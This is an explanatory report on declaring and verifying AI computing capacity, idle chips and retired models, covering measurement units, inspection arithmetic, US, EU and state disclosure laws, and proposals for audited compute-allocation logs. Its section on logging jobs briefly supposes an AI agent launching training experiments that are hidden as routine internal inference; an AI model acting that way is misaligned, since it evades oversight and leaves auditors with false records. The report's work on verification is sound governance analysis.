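# Declaring and verifying AI computing capacity and retired AI models

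## What there is to declare, and what it means to verify it

Advanced AI systems run on specialized processors. The number of processors that a company or country holds limits which models it can train and how many people it can serve with them. Many proposals for regulating AI therefore begin with an inventory of how many of these processors exist, who has them, where they are and what they are being used for. A declaration is a formal statement of such facts by a company or state. Verification is an outsider's check of whether the declaration is true. Both ideas also apply to AI models, especially those that a company has withdrawn.

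The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, makes the case for starting with hardware. Training an advanced model takes enormous computing power ("compute"), and the machines that supply it are bulky enough for outsiders to find and count. Few companies own them, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms can't be tracked this way because anyone can copy them. Nobody can yet reliably verify what goes on inside a model, but the Board thinks outsiders could check, now or soon, how much compute there is, where it is, and how it is split between training models and using them.

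### Chips, clusters and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Engineers mount several chips in a server and wire many servers together into a cluster, so thousands of chips can work on one job. A data center is the building, or group of buildings, that houses clusters and supplies them with power and cooling. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which draws on a dataset of over 500 systems, the largest system had passed 100,000 chips by early 2025 and used as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI is a research organization that estimates AI hardware from public evidence. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the 2026 capacity of Colossus 2, a site belonging to Elon Musk's xAI, at the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, compared with 100,000 for the leading site of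 mid-2024.

A bare count of chips is misleading because chips differ in speed. Nvidia's A100, its best chip in 2021, has roughly a third of the H100's rated speed. A site with 10,000 of each holds 20,000 chips but only about 13,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* converts chips to H100e using each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a project that forecasts AI development, instead uses Total Processing Performance, a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure. The forecast leaves out any chip that scores below 4,000 or has too little performance per unit of area.

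Anyone drafting a declaration has to choose which chips to count and how to measure them. If chips below a cut-off don't count, someone who owns many chips just below it can declare nothing. Measuring chips by peak speed leaves out memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but much more memory, so it serves large models better, yet it counts as exactly one H100-equivalent (H100e). A regulator would do well to ask for the number of chips of each type and do the conversion itself.

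The other unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run in total FLOP. That total is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that peak the job achieves, and the duration in seconds. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Ten thousand of them, working for 30 days at 40% of peak, perform about 2 × 10^25 operations.

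As a rough rule of thumb, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW). The chips alone, at 700 watts each, draw 7 MW. To estimate the power for a whole site, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by 1.82, to cover the other parts of the servers, the network and storage, and then by the ratio of the building's total power to that of its computing equipment. With a ratio of 1.1, the result is 14 MW. An online listing, *Power & grid demand*, gives 35 MW for a Meta cluster of 24,576 H100s, which is also 14 MW per 10,000, but this is so close to the formula's result that the figure probably came from the formula. Newer chips do more computation per watt. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's mixed stock of chips needs over 10 gigawatts, or about 7 MW per 10,000 H100e. Ten megawatts is therefore too low for a real H100 site and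 too high for a new one of equal speed, by a factor of up to about 1.5 in each direction, but it is close enough to show that a large cluster needs an industrial-scale power supply.

### From factory to scrap

A chip leaves the factory, goes into a server, and travels to a buyer who installs it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a lag of several months between Nvidia's sale of a chip and the day a customer can use it. If a manufacturer sells 500,000 chips a month and the lag is three months, 1.5 million sold chips are in warehouses, on ships or in unfinished data centers at any moment. A comparison of sales with installed chips will then show a gap of that size even if no buyer has diverted any, and a diversion of 50,000 chips would be hard to spot within it.

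Installed capacity means all the chips in place in a data center, whether or not they are working. Idle chips include those that are switched off, held as spares for failed units, or powered up and waiting for a job. An owner can put most idle chips to work quickly, so a report of current activity alone understates what the owner could do next week. A report of installed capacity alone can make a data center seem busier than it is, because it counts idle chips too.

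Eventually newer chips make the old ones uneconomic, and the owner stores them, sells them, or sends them to be recycled or destroyed. Only the last two take a chip out of the world's stock. A resold chip goes on computing for somebody else, and a stored one is idle capacity in a different building. An inspector could therefore keep a ledger like the one an accountant keeps for cash:

chips made = chips in transit + chips installed + chips in storage + chips destroyed + chips missing

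The inspector can only calculate the number of missing chips by subtraction, so that number includes every error in the other figures. A sloppy record of destroyed chips would make it useless.

Ownership also complicates declarations, because many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies. The chips' owner, the operator of the building and the user may be three different firms in different countries. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points to renting capacity in another jurisdiction as a way around checks that depend on a chip's location or on tracing shipments. A chip can be where its owner declared it while the user's government knows nothing about the work it is doing.

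### From training to deletion

A training run produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model to produce outputs, which is called inference. A company may use a new model internally for a while before releasing it. It usually releases the model through both a consumer app and an application programming interface (API), which lets developers connect their own software to the model for a fee. It also withdraws the model one channel at a time.

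A model can be retired from some products and remain available through others, as happened with GPT-5.5. OpenAI released the model on 23 April 2026 and opened it to API customers a day later, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). In September, Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that the model would leave those three products on 14 October. OpenAI's notice for that day, headed "Retiring GPT-5.5" and reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), states that "This change does not affect API access." Less than six months after release, the model was therefore retired for ChatGPT subscribers but still available to developers through the API. Business Today noted that access within Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would depend on whether a person signed in with a subscription or an API key. On 30 October OpenAI also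 told approved life-science customers that they could continue to use a specialized version, GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research.

OpenAI ordinarily retires a model from ChatGPT before removing it from the API. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced the retirement of two older models, o3 and GPT-4.5, from ChatGPT and said that nothing would change in the API. GPT-4.5 was retired in the reverse order, since OpenAI had already removed it from the API, as The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* pointed out.

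API shutdown comes later for most models. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, relays a company email with shutdown dates for a batch of older models, starting on 23 July 2026. Shutdown ends customers' access, but the company may keep the weights, run them internally, or delete them, and a customer who gets an error message cannot tell which. A "retired model" is one withdrawn from some or all uses, whether or not its weights still exist. A useful declaration would have to state separately which channels are still open and what happened to the weights. The fate of the weights is much harder to check, because a stored copy draws no power and fits on ordinary drives. Proving that no copy survives is a separate problem.

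### Who discloses to whom

A company can disclose information to the public or to a regulator, and a state can disclose it to another state. Disclosing the same figure, such as the number of chips at one site, has different benefits and risks in each case.

Public disclosure consists mostly of what companies choose to announce and what they must tell investors and planning offices. Anyone can check it, but only from outside. Epoch AI, for instance, has no right to inspect data centers. It finds them through news and satellite images, then estimates their capacity with the help of permits and company statements.

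A regulator can have that right, along with the power to punish false reporting and a duty to keep accurate reports confidential. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a possible design in which a developer would notify its government, or an international body, before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the compute would confirm the notification before letting the job start. Two firms with different interests would report the same event, so both would have to take part in a lie. This safeguard is weaker when the developer owns its data centers, because the same firm then makes both reports. Some jurisdictions already require developers to report on their systems, but the Board insists that such self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

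States have no regulator above them, so each side has to judge the other's declaration using the access the agreement grants and whatever its own intelligence services can find. A state also declares largely on behalf of companies, so its declaration can be false because the government lied or because a company misled the government, and the other side may not be able to tell which. This is the most demanding case. The standard that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets for it is that verification should work even against states determined to conceal what they are doing.

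### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Both terms come from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors check whether all the declared material is there and whether the state has more elsewhere. Baker and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI without using these terms. Their framework separates verifying that declared uses of compute comply with the rules from verifying that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires showing both that the use of known data centers is fully accounted for and that there are no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

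Checking that a list is correct is easier than checking that it is complete, because the inspector knows where to look. Sampling also keeps the number of checks small. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 5% of entries false, 60 checks give a 95% chance, whether the list has ten thousand entries or a million. The inspector must be free to choose which entries to check, and the owner must not be able to move chips between visits. But no sample drawn from the list, however large, will include chips that the owner left off it.

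Checking that a declaration is complete is still manageable at a known site, because the number of chip-hours available is limited. A data center with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs add up to 60 million, 12 million remain, equivalent to about 16,700 chips running continuously all month. Those hours were either idle or used for undeclared work. A declaration should therefore cover idle capacity, since an owner who can claim any amount of idle time without proof can use it to hide work. The inspector at least knows which building to examine and how many hours need explaining.

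There is no list of hidden sites and no ceiling on their number. The evidence consists of searches that found nothing, and its strength depends on how likely each search was to find a site if one existed. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has a secret data center. If a search that would detect such a site half the time, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing, the estimate falls to 11%. If the search would detect it 90% of the time, the estimate falls to about 2%. It never reaches zero, and in practice nobody knows how likely a search is to find a site whose owner is trying to hide it.

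Two things make it easier to check that a declaration is complete. First, inspectors only need to rule out undeclared collections of chips big enough to matter. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which requires megawatts of power, as well as equipment and staff. Second, they propose six largely independent layers of evidence, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. The layers are security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues say much of the technology has yet to be built or stress-tested. The layers also differ in how useful they are for finding undeclared sites. A power meter reveals a good deal about the servers it is attached to, but it cannot help inspectors find a building they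 have not heard of. People who know about the building and intelligence agencies look more likely to expose it, but Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of those layers unclear.

### What a duty to disclose might do

A duty to disclose changes the incentives of the people subject to it, and could change them in either direction. So far we have left this out by taking the owner's decision to declare as given.

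A duty to declare computing capacity may help reveal it. Once the duty exists, leaving chips out is a violation whatever they were used for, and an employee or foreign intelligence service that learns of an unlisted site can point to a signed declaration that omits it. Baker and colleagues note that refusing to cooperate can itself count as a breach, as it can in nuclear non-proliferation. Declaring can also bring benefits. Under the licensing system that the UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses, only certified developers from participating jurisdictions would get access to large-scale compute.

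The same duty may give owners a reason to hide capacity. The Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which basic facts such as location or capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information. A rival can use a list of data centers to choose targets for espionage or sabotage. A government that knows of a cluster can later restrict it, tax it or demand its use. An owner who expects any of this has a new motive to keep some chips off the list, or to move the work to a country without one. The effect probably depends on who receives the information, since a confidential report to a domestic regulator reveals much less than a declaration to a military rival. The evidence from law, theory, arms control and measurement has to show whether a duty to disclose reveals more capacity than it causes owners to hide.

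## What laws and companies disclose now

In October 2023 the US government ordered the owners of the country's largest AI clusters to report their location and total computing power. The order lasted less than fifteen months. The AI laws that California, New York and the European Union have passed since that order was issued mostly concern models. These laws use computing power to decide which developers must comply, but only the EU law lets a regulator ask developers for the amount. The closest thing to a register of computing capacity is an EU energy-saving scheme, whose forms have no field for AI chips.

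### The American duty to declare clusters

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) imposed two reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defense. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models" had to report on training, on who held the weights and how they protected them, and on the results of safety tests. The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

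Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. Depending on the number format, a cluster would reach the second threshold with about 50,000 H100s (8-bit) or 100,000 (16-bit). That threshold applied only to machines in a single data center, so an owner with ten sites of 40,000 H100s each could have declared none of them.

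In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that also administers export controls, proposed making the reports routine. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Commerce, BIS Proposes Rule To Require Reporting From Companies* (2024) described an ongoing duty on anyone developing, acquiring or possessing advanced models and clusters. Every quarter, companies would have notified BIS of training runs and cluster acquisitions above the thresholds, or affirmed that they had none, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The affirmation is useful for completeness because a company with an unreported cluster would have had to sign a false statement instead of just staying silent.

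The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have sent the company written questions after each notification, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS wanted to judge whether the technology was safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and was unlikely to be misused by foreign adversaries, so the questions concerned the models much more than the hardware. BIS did not propose routine inspections, although the Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect records and premises. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) confirms that Commerce relied on that act.

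Before it published the proposal, Commerce had collected the first responses to a similar mandatory survey from major developers and compute providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The public has not seen these responses, and the Defense Production Act generally protects them from publication. NOTUS reports that technology groups had threatened to challenge the order. President Trump revoked it before any court ruled on it, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The Commerce rule was still a draft then and never took effect.

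### Voluntary commitments in Washington

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order also tells agencies to develop tests of models' hacking abilities and share information about software vulnerabilities. Participation is voluntary, and Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes a policy built around cybersecurity and national security, with no formal requirements for developers. A company that took part in full would not have to disclose what its model was trained on or how many chips it owned.

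The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The one-page document describes four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all this.

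None of the four layers concerns computing capacity. An auditor might want records of chip use to confirm that a company monitors every model it runs, but the accord doesn't give auditors a right to them. Nvidia's signature is a missed opportunity because the text is about companies that train and deploy models. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold and to whom, which is where any inventory would start.

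The accord's text is also weak. The National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and does not require companies to publish the audits. In *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security Newswire), a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment criticizes the statement that the signers "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. The former official argues that a government lawyer would strike both words from a binding agreement because nobody could ever show that a company had broken it.

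The signers agreed to some deadlines when they met administration officials on 3 December, according to a Reuters summary of the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Outsiders can at least ask whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline. But the commitments in the summary all concern models and the people who supervise them, and none would produce a figure for chips, idle capacity or compute use.

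### State laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

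Each developer determines for itself whether its training compute brings it under SB 53. It doesn't have to report the number, and the state has no routine way to check. The risk summaries are the part of the law most likely to reveal something about a retired model that the company still runs internally. But the company would describe a risk in them, and wouldn't have to list the models or say whether it had deleted any weights.

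The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is close to California's law. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Because the office will be permanent and have its own staff, it could become a natural recipient for declarations of compute, but the act does not require any.

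State laws also face a federal challenge. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to contest state AI laws, and asked for a proposal to Congress that would override many of them. The laws his order singles out include those that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. According to *White House Executive Order* (Payne, 2025), the proposal is meant to leave alone state laws on AI compute and data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. A state that required data centers to declare their chips might therefore be less exposed to federal challenge than one that required developers to describe their models. This protection is weak, because the exemption is only part of a proposed law and "infrastructure" could mean only buildings and power lines.

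### European law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to report training compute. Providers of general-purpose AI models must document the computing resources used for training, such as the number of operations, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless their models are classed as posing systemic risk.

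The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. At 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100s would reach that threshold in about 15 days. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The AI Office can request further information and evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But each notification covers only one model, so it shows that the provider had access to enough chips for that training run, without showing what else the provider owns or rents.

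A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a standard form for the documentation, including entries for training time, compute and energy that go to the authorities but not to customers. Providers who sign also agree to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release. This preserves a record of a withdrawn model, but not of what happened to its weights. Meta declined to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both companies.

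The EU collects data on capacity under a different law, the Energy Efficiency Directive. Every data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power demand must report once a year to a European database, except those used only for defense and civil protection. Operators report their site's location, owner, floor area, installed power demand, energy and water consumption, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. Using Epoch AI's allowance for servers and networking, 500 kilowatts can power about 390 H100s, while the US order would not have required reports on some clusters more than a hundred times that size.

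An inspector could use these figures to estimate how heavily a site is used. If a site has 100 megawatts of installed computing demand and its equipment uses 613 gigawatt-hours in a year, the average load is 70 megawatts, or 70% of the installed demand. Idle capacity may explain some or all of the remaining 30%, but so may empty racks or working chips that drew less than their rated power, and an inspector can't tell which from the form. The form also doesn't separate AI chips from ordinary servers. The Commission publishes totals and keeps the entries for individual sites confidential, so outsiders can't compare a site's declaration with a satellite image of it.

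Only about a third of the data centers that should have reported did so in the first round, which had a deadline in September 2024. Late national legislation and confusion over a new form probably explain much of this, so operators were not necessarily hiding anything. The low response still makes verification harder, because with about two-thirds of these sites missing from the register, inspectors can infer almost nothing about an owner's intentions from a site's absence.

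The table sets these duties side by side. "None" means that the text requires no specific report on the subject.

| Text | Installed capacity | Idle capacity | Use of compute | Retired models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Location and total computing power of very large clusters | None | Training of dual-use models | Who holds the weights, but not whether the model is withdrawn |
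| Commerce proposal of 2024 (never final) | Acquisition of very large clusters, quarterly | None | Training runs above 10^26 operations, quarterly | As above |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | None | None | Compute, time and energy for each model's training, on request | Old documentation kept for ten years under the code |
| EU data center scheme | Installed power demand of each site, yearly | None, though average load can be calculated | Total energy use, not divided by task | None |
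| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | None | None | None, though 10^26 operations is the threshold for coverage | None |
| White House accord and December statement (voluntary) | None | None | None | None |

No entry in the table covers idle capacity. Even reports under the revoked US order would not have shown how much of a cluster's computing power was in use. Legislators have also said little about retiring models, perhaps because they wrote these laws to control the release of new ones.

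### What companies publish of their own accord

Companies could fill some of these gaps voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic record of whether they do. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each for whether the company discloses a particular fact about its flagship model or its own practices. The researchers invited companies to submit reports, and gathered the information themselves for the six they scored without a report, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. They then gave the companies a chance to respond and disclose more.

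The average score on the index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and xAI. But companies that appeared in both years also dropped, OpenAI by 14 points, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost six points or fewer. Harder indicators would explain a similar drop across companies better than these uneven ones, so some companies probably became more secretive.

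Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with training data and the use and effects of models after release. In 2024, several companies had revealed the compute and hardware behind their flagship models for the first time, after the researchers asked them to submit reports. But not all of them kept doing so. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours. A year later it disclosed neither figure, even though its overall score was among the three highest.

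AI21's numbers allow a rough check that outsiders lose when companies don't publish such figures. If the company used H100s at 40% of their 16-bit speed of about 10^15 operations per second, the run would have taken around 420,000 chip-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip for the whole site, that comes to about 590,000 kilowatt-hours, within the reported range. The match does not prove the claim, because AI21 may have calculated its energy use from its compute in the same way. But two figures that have to agree are harder to invent than one, and a regulator could test them properly against an electricity bill.

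Nine of the 100 indicators concern compute. They cover the compute for the final training run, the total including experiments, the duration, the hardware, the provider, energy, carbon, water, and how the company divides compute among the teams working on the model. The last resembles the proposals for regular reports on compute allocation. All nine are about building one flagship model, so a company could score full marks on them without disclosing the chips that serve its customers, train its other models or sit idle. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure in many of the weakest areas.

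### Whose law can reach a data center

A government can claim authority over data centers on its territory and over companies based there, even for what those companies do abroad. The withdrawn Commerce proposal used both grounds, covering American companies, including their foreign branches, and people located in the United States. The EU's AI Act is based on market access and binds any provider that offers a model in Europe, wherever the model was trained. It does not cover chips abroad that never contribute to such a model.

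*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far authority over companies could extend. It used public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, and recorded the nationality of each operator, the firm that ran the site or provided cloud services from it. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the projects' investment value, and 56% of the value of projects described as having AI uses. Chinese companies operated 5% of the investment value. Operators from the host country accounted for only 11%, so a foreign firm may still run a data center that a government pays for at home.

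The researchers then combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American firms operate 48% of the other 46%, US law could reach 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76% of the total. Using the share for AI projects instead gives 80%. On these numbers, a US reporting law that covered American operators abroad would produce nearly a world inventory, which no other country could do alone.

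The 76% is best treated as a rough guess, partly because it uses investment as a stand-in for computing power, and a dollar buys different amounts in different countries. The 54% comes from a survey of hyperscale data centers, the very large sites of the biggest cloud and internet companies, and may not hold for AI chips. Richardson and colleagues found no operator for 36% of the investment value. If American firms ran all of those projects, the 76% would rise to about 93%. Including the missing data on China would lower the American share, and this gap may matter more, since some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction.

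The share that US law cannot reach probably includes the capacity that a rival state most wants to hide. A Chinese operator in China has no reason to answer an American questionnaire. In other countries, the host government might forbid operators to answer, and the US government would then have to negotiate, as it has over access to data stored abroad. Some operators also lack the information an inspector would want. Equinix, which the study counts as an operator, rents out space in which customers install their own machines. It can measure the power a customer draws, but it would need the customer's cooperation to count the chips or find out what they were doing.

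## How a company could report its use of compute, including idle chips

No law requires AI companies to report how many of their chips are idle. Two November 2026 proposals from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecasts, would have companies report this regularly as part of an account of how they divide all their computing time. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies should report this information and have outside auditors check it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how a company could produce such a report.

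The group wants the disclosures mainly for "pacing", which means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of AI capability. Lifland argues that a company can evade almost any limit on AI research by using chips that nobody monitors. If a government banned companies from using their newest models for research until some months after training, an auditor who saw only some of the chips couldn't tell whether a banned model was running on the others. Safety rules have the same problem, since a company could switch off a safeguard on chips the auditor doesn't know about.

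Lifland also thinks a system of advance notification isn't enough, because it would control only large training runs. Researchers would go on improving their algorithms while a run was on hold, and the improvements would take effect all at once when the run went ahead. To slow that research, a regulator has to know how much compute the research uses. Lifland has medium confidence in these arguments. In a blog post of the same title (2026), Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the share of compute for making AI more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway AI progress by a year. They published quickly and say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the plan.

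### Logging every job

The company would start by building a database with an entry for every job it runs. Dean and Larsen divide jobs into research and development, inference for customers, inference for the company's own use, and monitoring. Each entry gives the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the period, and the person or account responsible. Research entries also identify the code and datasets. Inference entries record which model ran, how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it processed, and whether the output feeds into training. They also include the transcript, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one.

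Each research job's entry also lists the AI agent that started the job, if there was one, and any further jobs that the job started. Without these links, a company could log an agent's work as routine internal inference while the agent was launching training experiments.

The proposal's sample log shows how an auditor could use such a database. One research job took 96,000 chip-hours, as much as 286 chips can supply in two weeks, so an auditor could ask which chips ran it. Another entry records a misuse classifier that read 41 million tokens, the same number as in one of the customer entries. If the log contained no job that produced those tokens, a job would be missing.

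The log should cover all the chips a company uses, including those it rents. Epoch AI distinguishes between using and owning chips in its estimates for five leading developers, because some of them work mainly on rented cloud capacity. For rented chips, the auditor can compare the log with the cloud company's invoices. For chips the developer owns, the auditor would need purchase records, electricity bills or a visit.

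### Converting chips to one unit

The company then converts the chip-hours of its different chips into a single unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. The conversion affects the reported shares whenever different kinds of work run on different chips. For example, if a company has 100,000 H100s serving customers and 100,000 newer chips, each 2.5 times as fast, doing research, then research uses half of the raw chip-hours but 71% of the converted ones. If the company rates the newer chips at only twice the speed of an H100, the reported research share falls to 67% with no change in how the chips are used.

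No single conversion ratio is correct, because chips also differ in memory and in the connections between them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists both among the things an outsider could measure. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios. If a company also published the chip-hours for each type of chip, readers could redo the calculation.

### Sorting the work

The most contentious step is deciding which jobs count as "capabilities" work. Dean and Larsen include anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. The main examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running internal inference that supports any of these. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs together.

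The result would look like the invented example below. The third column applies the shares to a company with one million H100-equivalents. This size is realistic, because ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* compares a stock of 1.2 million to Anthropic's compute. The last column shows the same company after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Example disclosure | H100-equivalents, out of 1 million | After reallocation |
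|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 640,000 | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 190,000 | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the company trains on the results | 2% | 20,000 | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 40,000 | 11% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 40,000 | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 70,000 | 7% |

The caption of the original chart counts the 2% as part of the 19%, but the shares add up to 100% only if the two are counted separately. Dean and Larsen's total of 66% for capabilities work includes the 2%. The 1% in the last column is the difference between their total of 20% and the 19% for research.

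The example resembles what little is known about one real company, Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of this, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Training, research and internal use took at least 66%, by the outlet's estimate, and the rest went to free access to Claude. These are shares of spending, which differ from shares of computing power if the company serves customers on cheaper chips. The breakdown has no line for idle chips, so their cost is presumably spread over the other categories. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides spending among them.

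Rules for counting compute can change what companies do as well as what they report. If only a model's final training run counted, a company could move work into earlier experiments, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one and report only the small one's compute. If safety tests counted toward a limit on research, a company could make room for other research by testing less. If two companies treated failed runs differently, their figures would not be comparable. Good accounting rules leave few loopholes, don't penalize precautions, and produce the same total for the same work in every company and country.

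Dean and Larsen's system closes loopholes well because it starts from all the chip-hours a company uses, including failed runs and preliminary experiments, whatever the company calls them. The separate lines for classifiers and non-capabilities research protect safety work. The system is weaker on consistency because each company would sort its own chip-hours. The definitions also leave some room for choice. Capabilities work is anything with a positive effect on capabilities, but research with "minimal" effects goes on the non-capabilities line, so two honest companies could classify the same project differently.

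### What counts as idle

Dean and Larsen define idle compute as chips that are switched off or not in use. Their three examples are spares for replacing failed chips, downtime, and new racks that haven't started work. A company with many failures or a recent delivery could therefore report a high share of idle chips without hiding anything.

A working chip is not idle in this sense, even if it runs well below its peak speed. A training run that achieves 40% of peak performance occupies its chips fully, and the other 60% can't be used for another large job. Definitions that ignore this distinction can produce very different numbers. TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* cites a software vendor's finding that companies leave 95% of their AI chip capacity unused. The article's author works for a business that promotes shared computing networks, and the data come from ordinary corporate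 cloud customers, so the figure is weak evidence about AI developers. But a regulator who asked for "unused capacity" without defining it could get 7% from one company and 60% from another, even if both used the same equipment in the same way.

The category matters because of the amount of work it could conceal. Seven percent of one million H100-equivalents is 70,000. If each performs 10^15 operations per second at peak, roughly an H100's 16-bit speed, and a job achieves 40% of that, then in 30 days they perform

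70,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is seven times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The chips would pass that threshold after about four days, and the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's law after 41 days. A company could do this even if 93% of the entries in its published disclosure were accurate.

The calculation gives an upper limit. Broken chips and racks without power or network connections can't compute, and spares scattered over several sites would be awkward to combine for one training run. If the 7% comes from every chip being down for an hour and forty minutes a day, there is no separate cluster. An auditor should therefore ask the company to report the three kinds of idleness separately. A block of 50,000 chips in one building that the company has called "not yet started" for two months deserves more attention than 50,000 spares in forty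 buildings.

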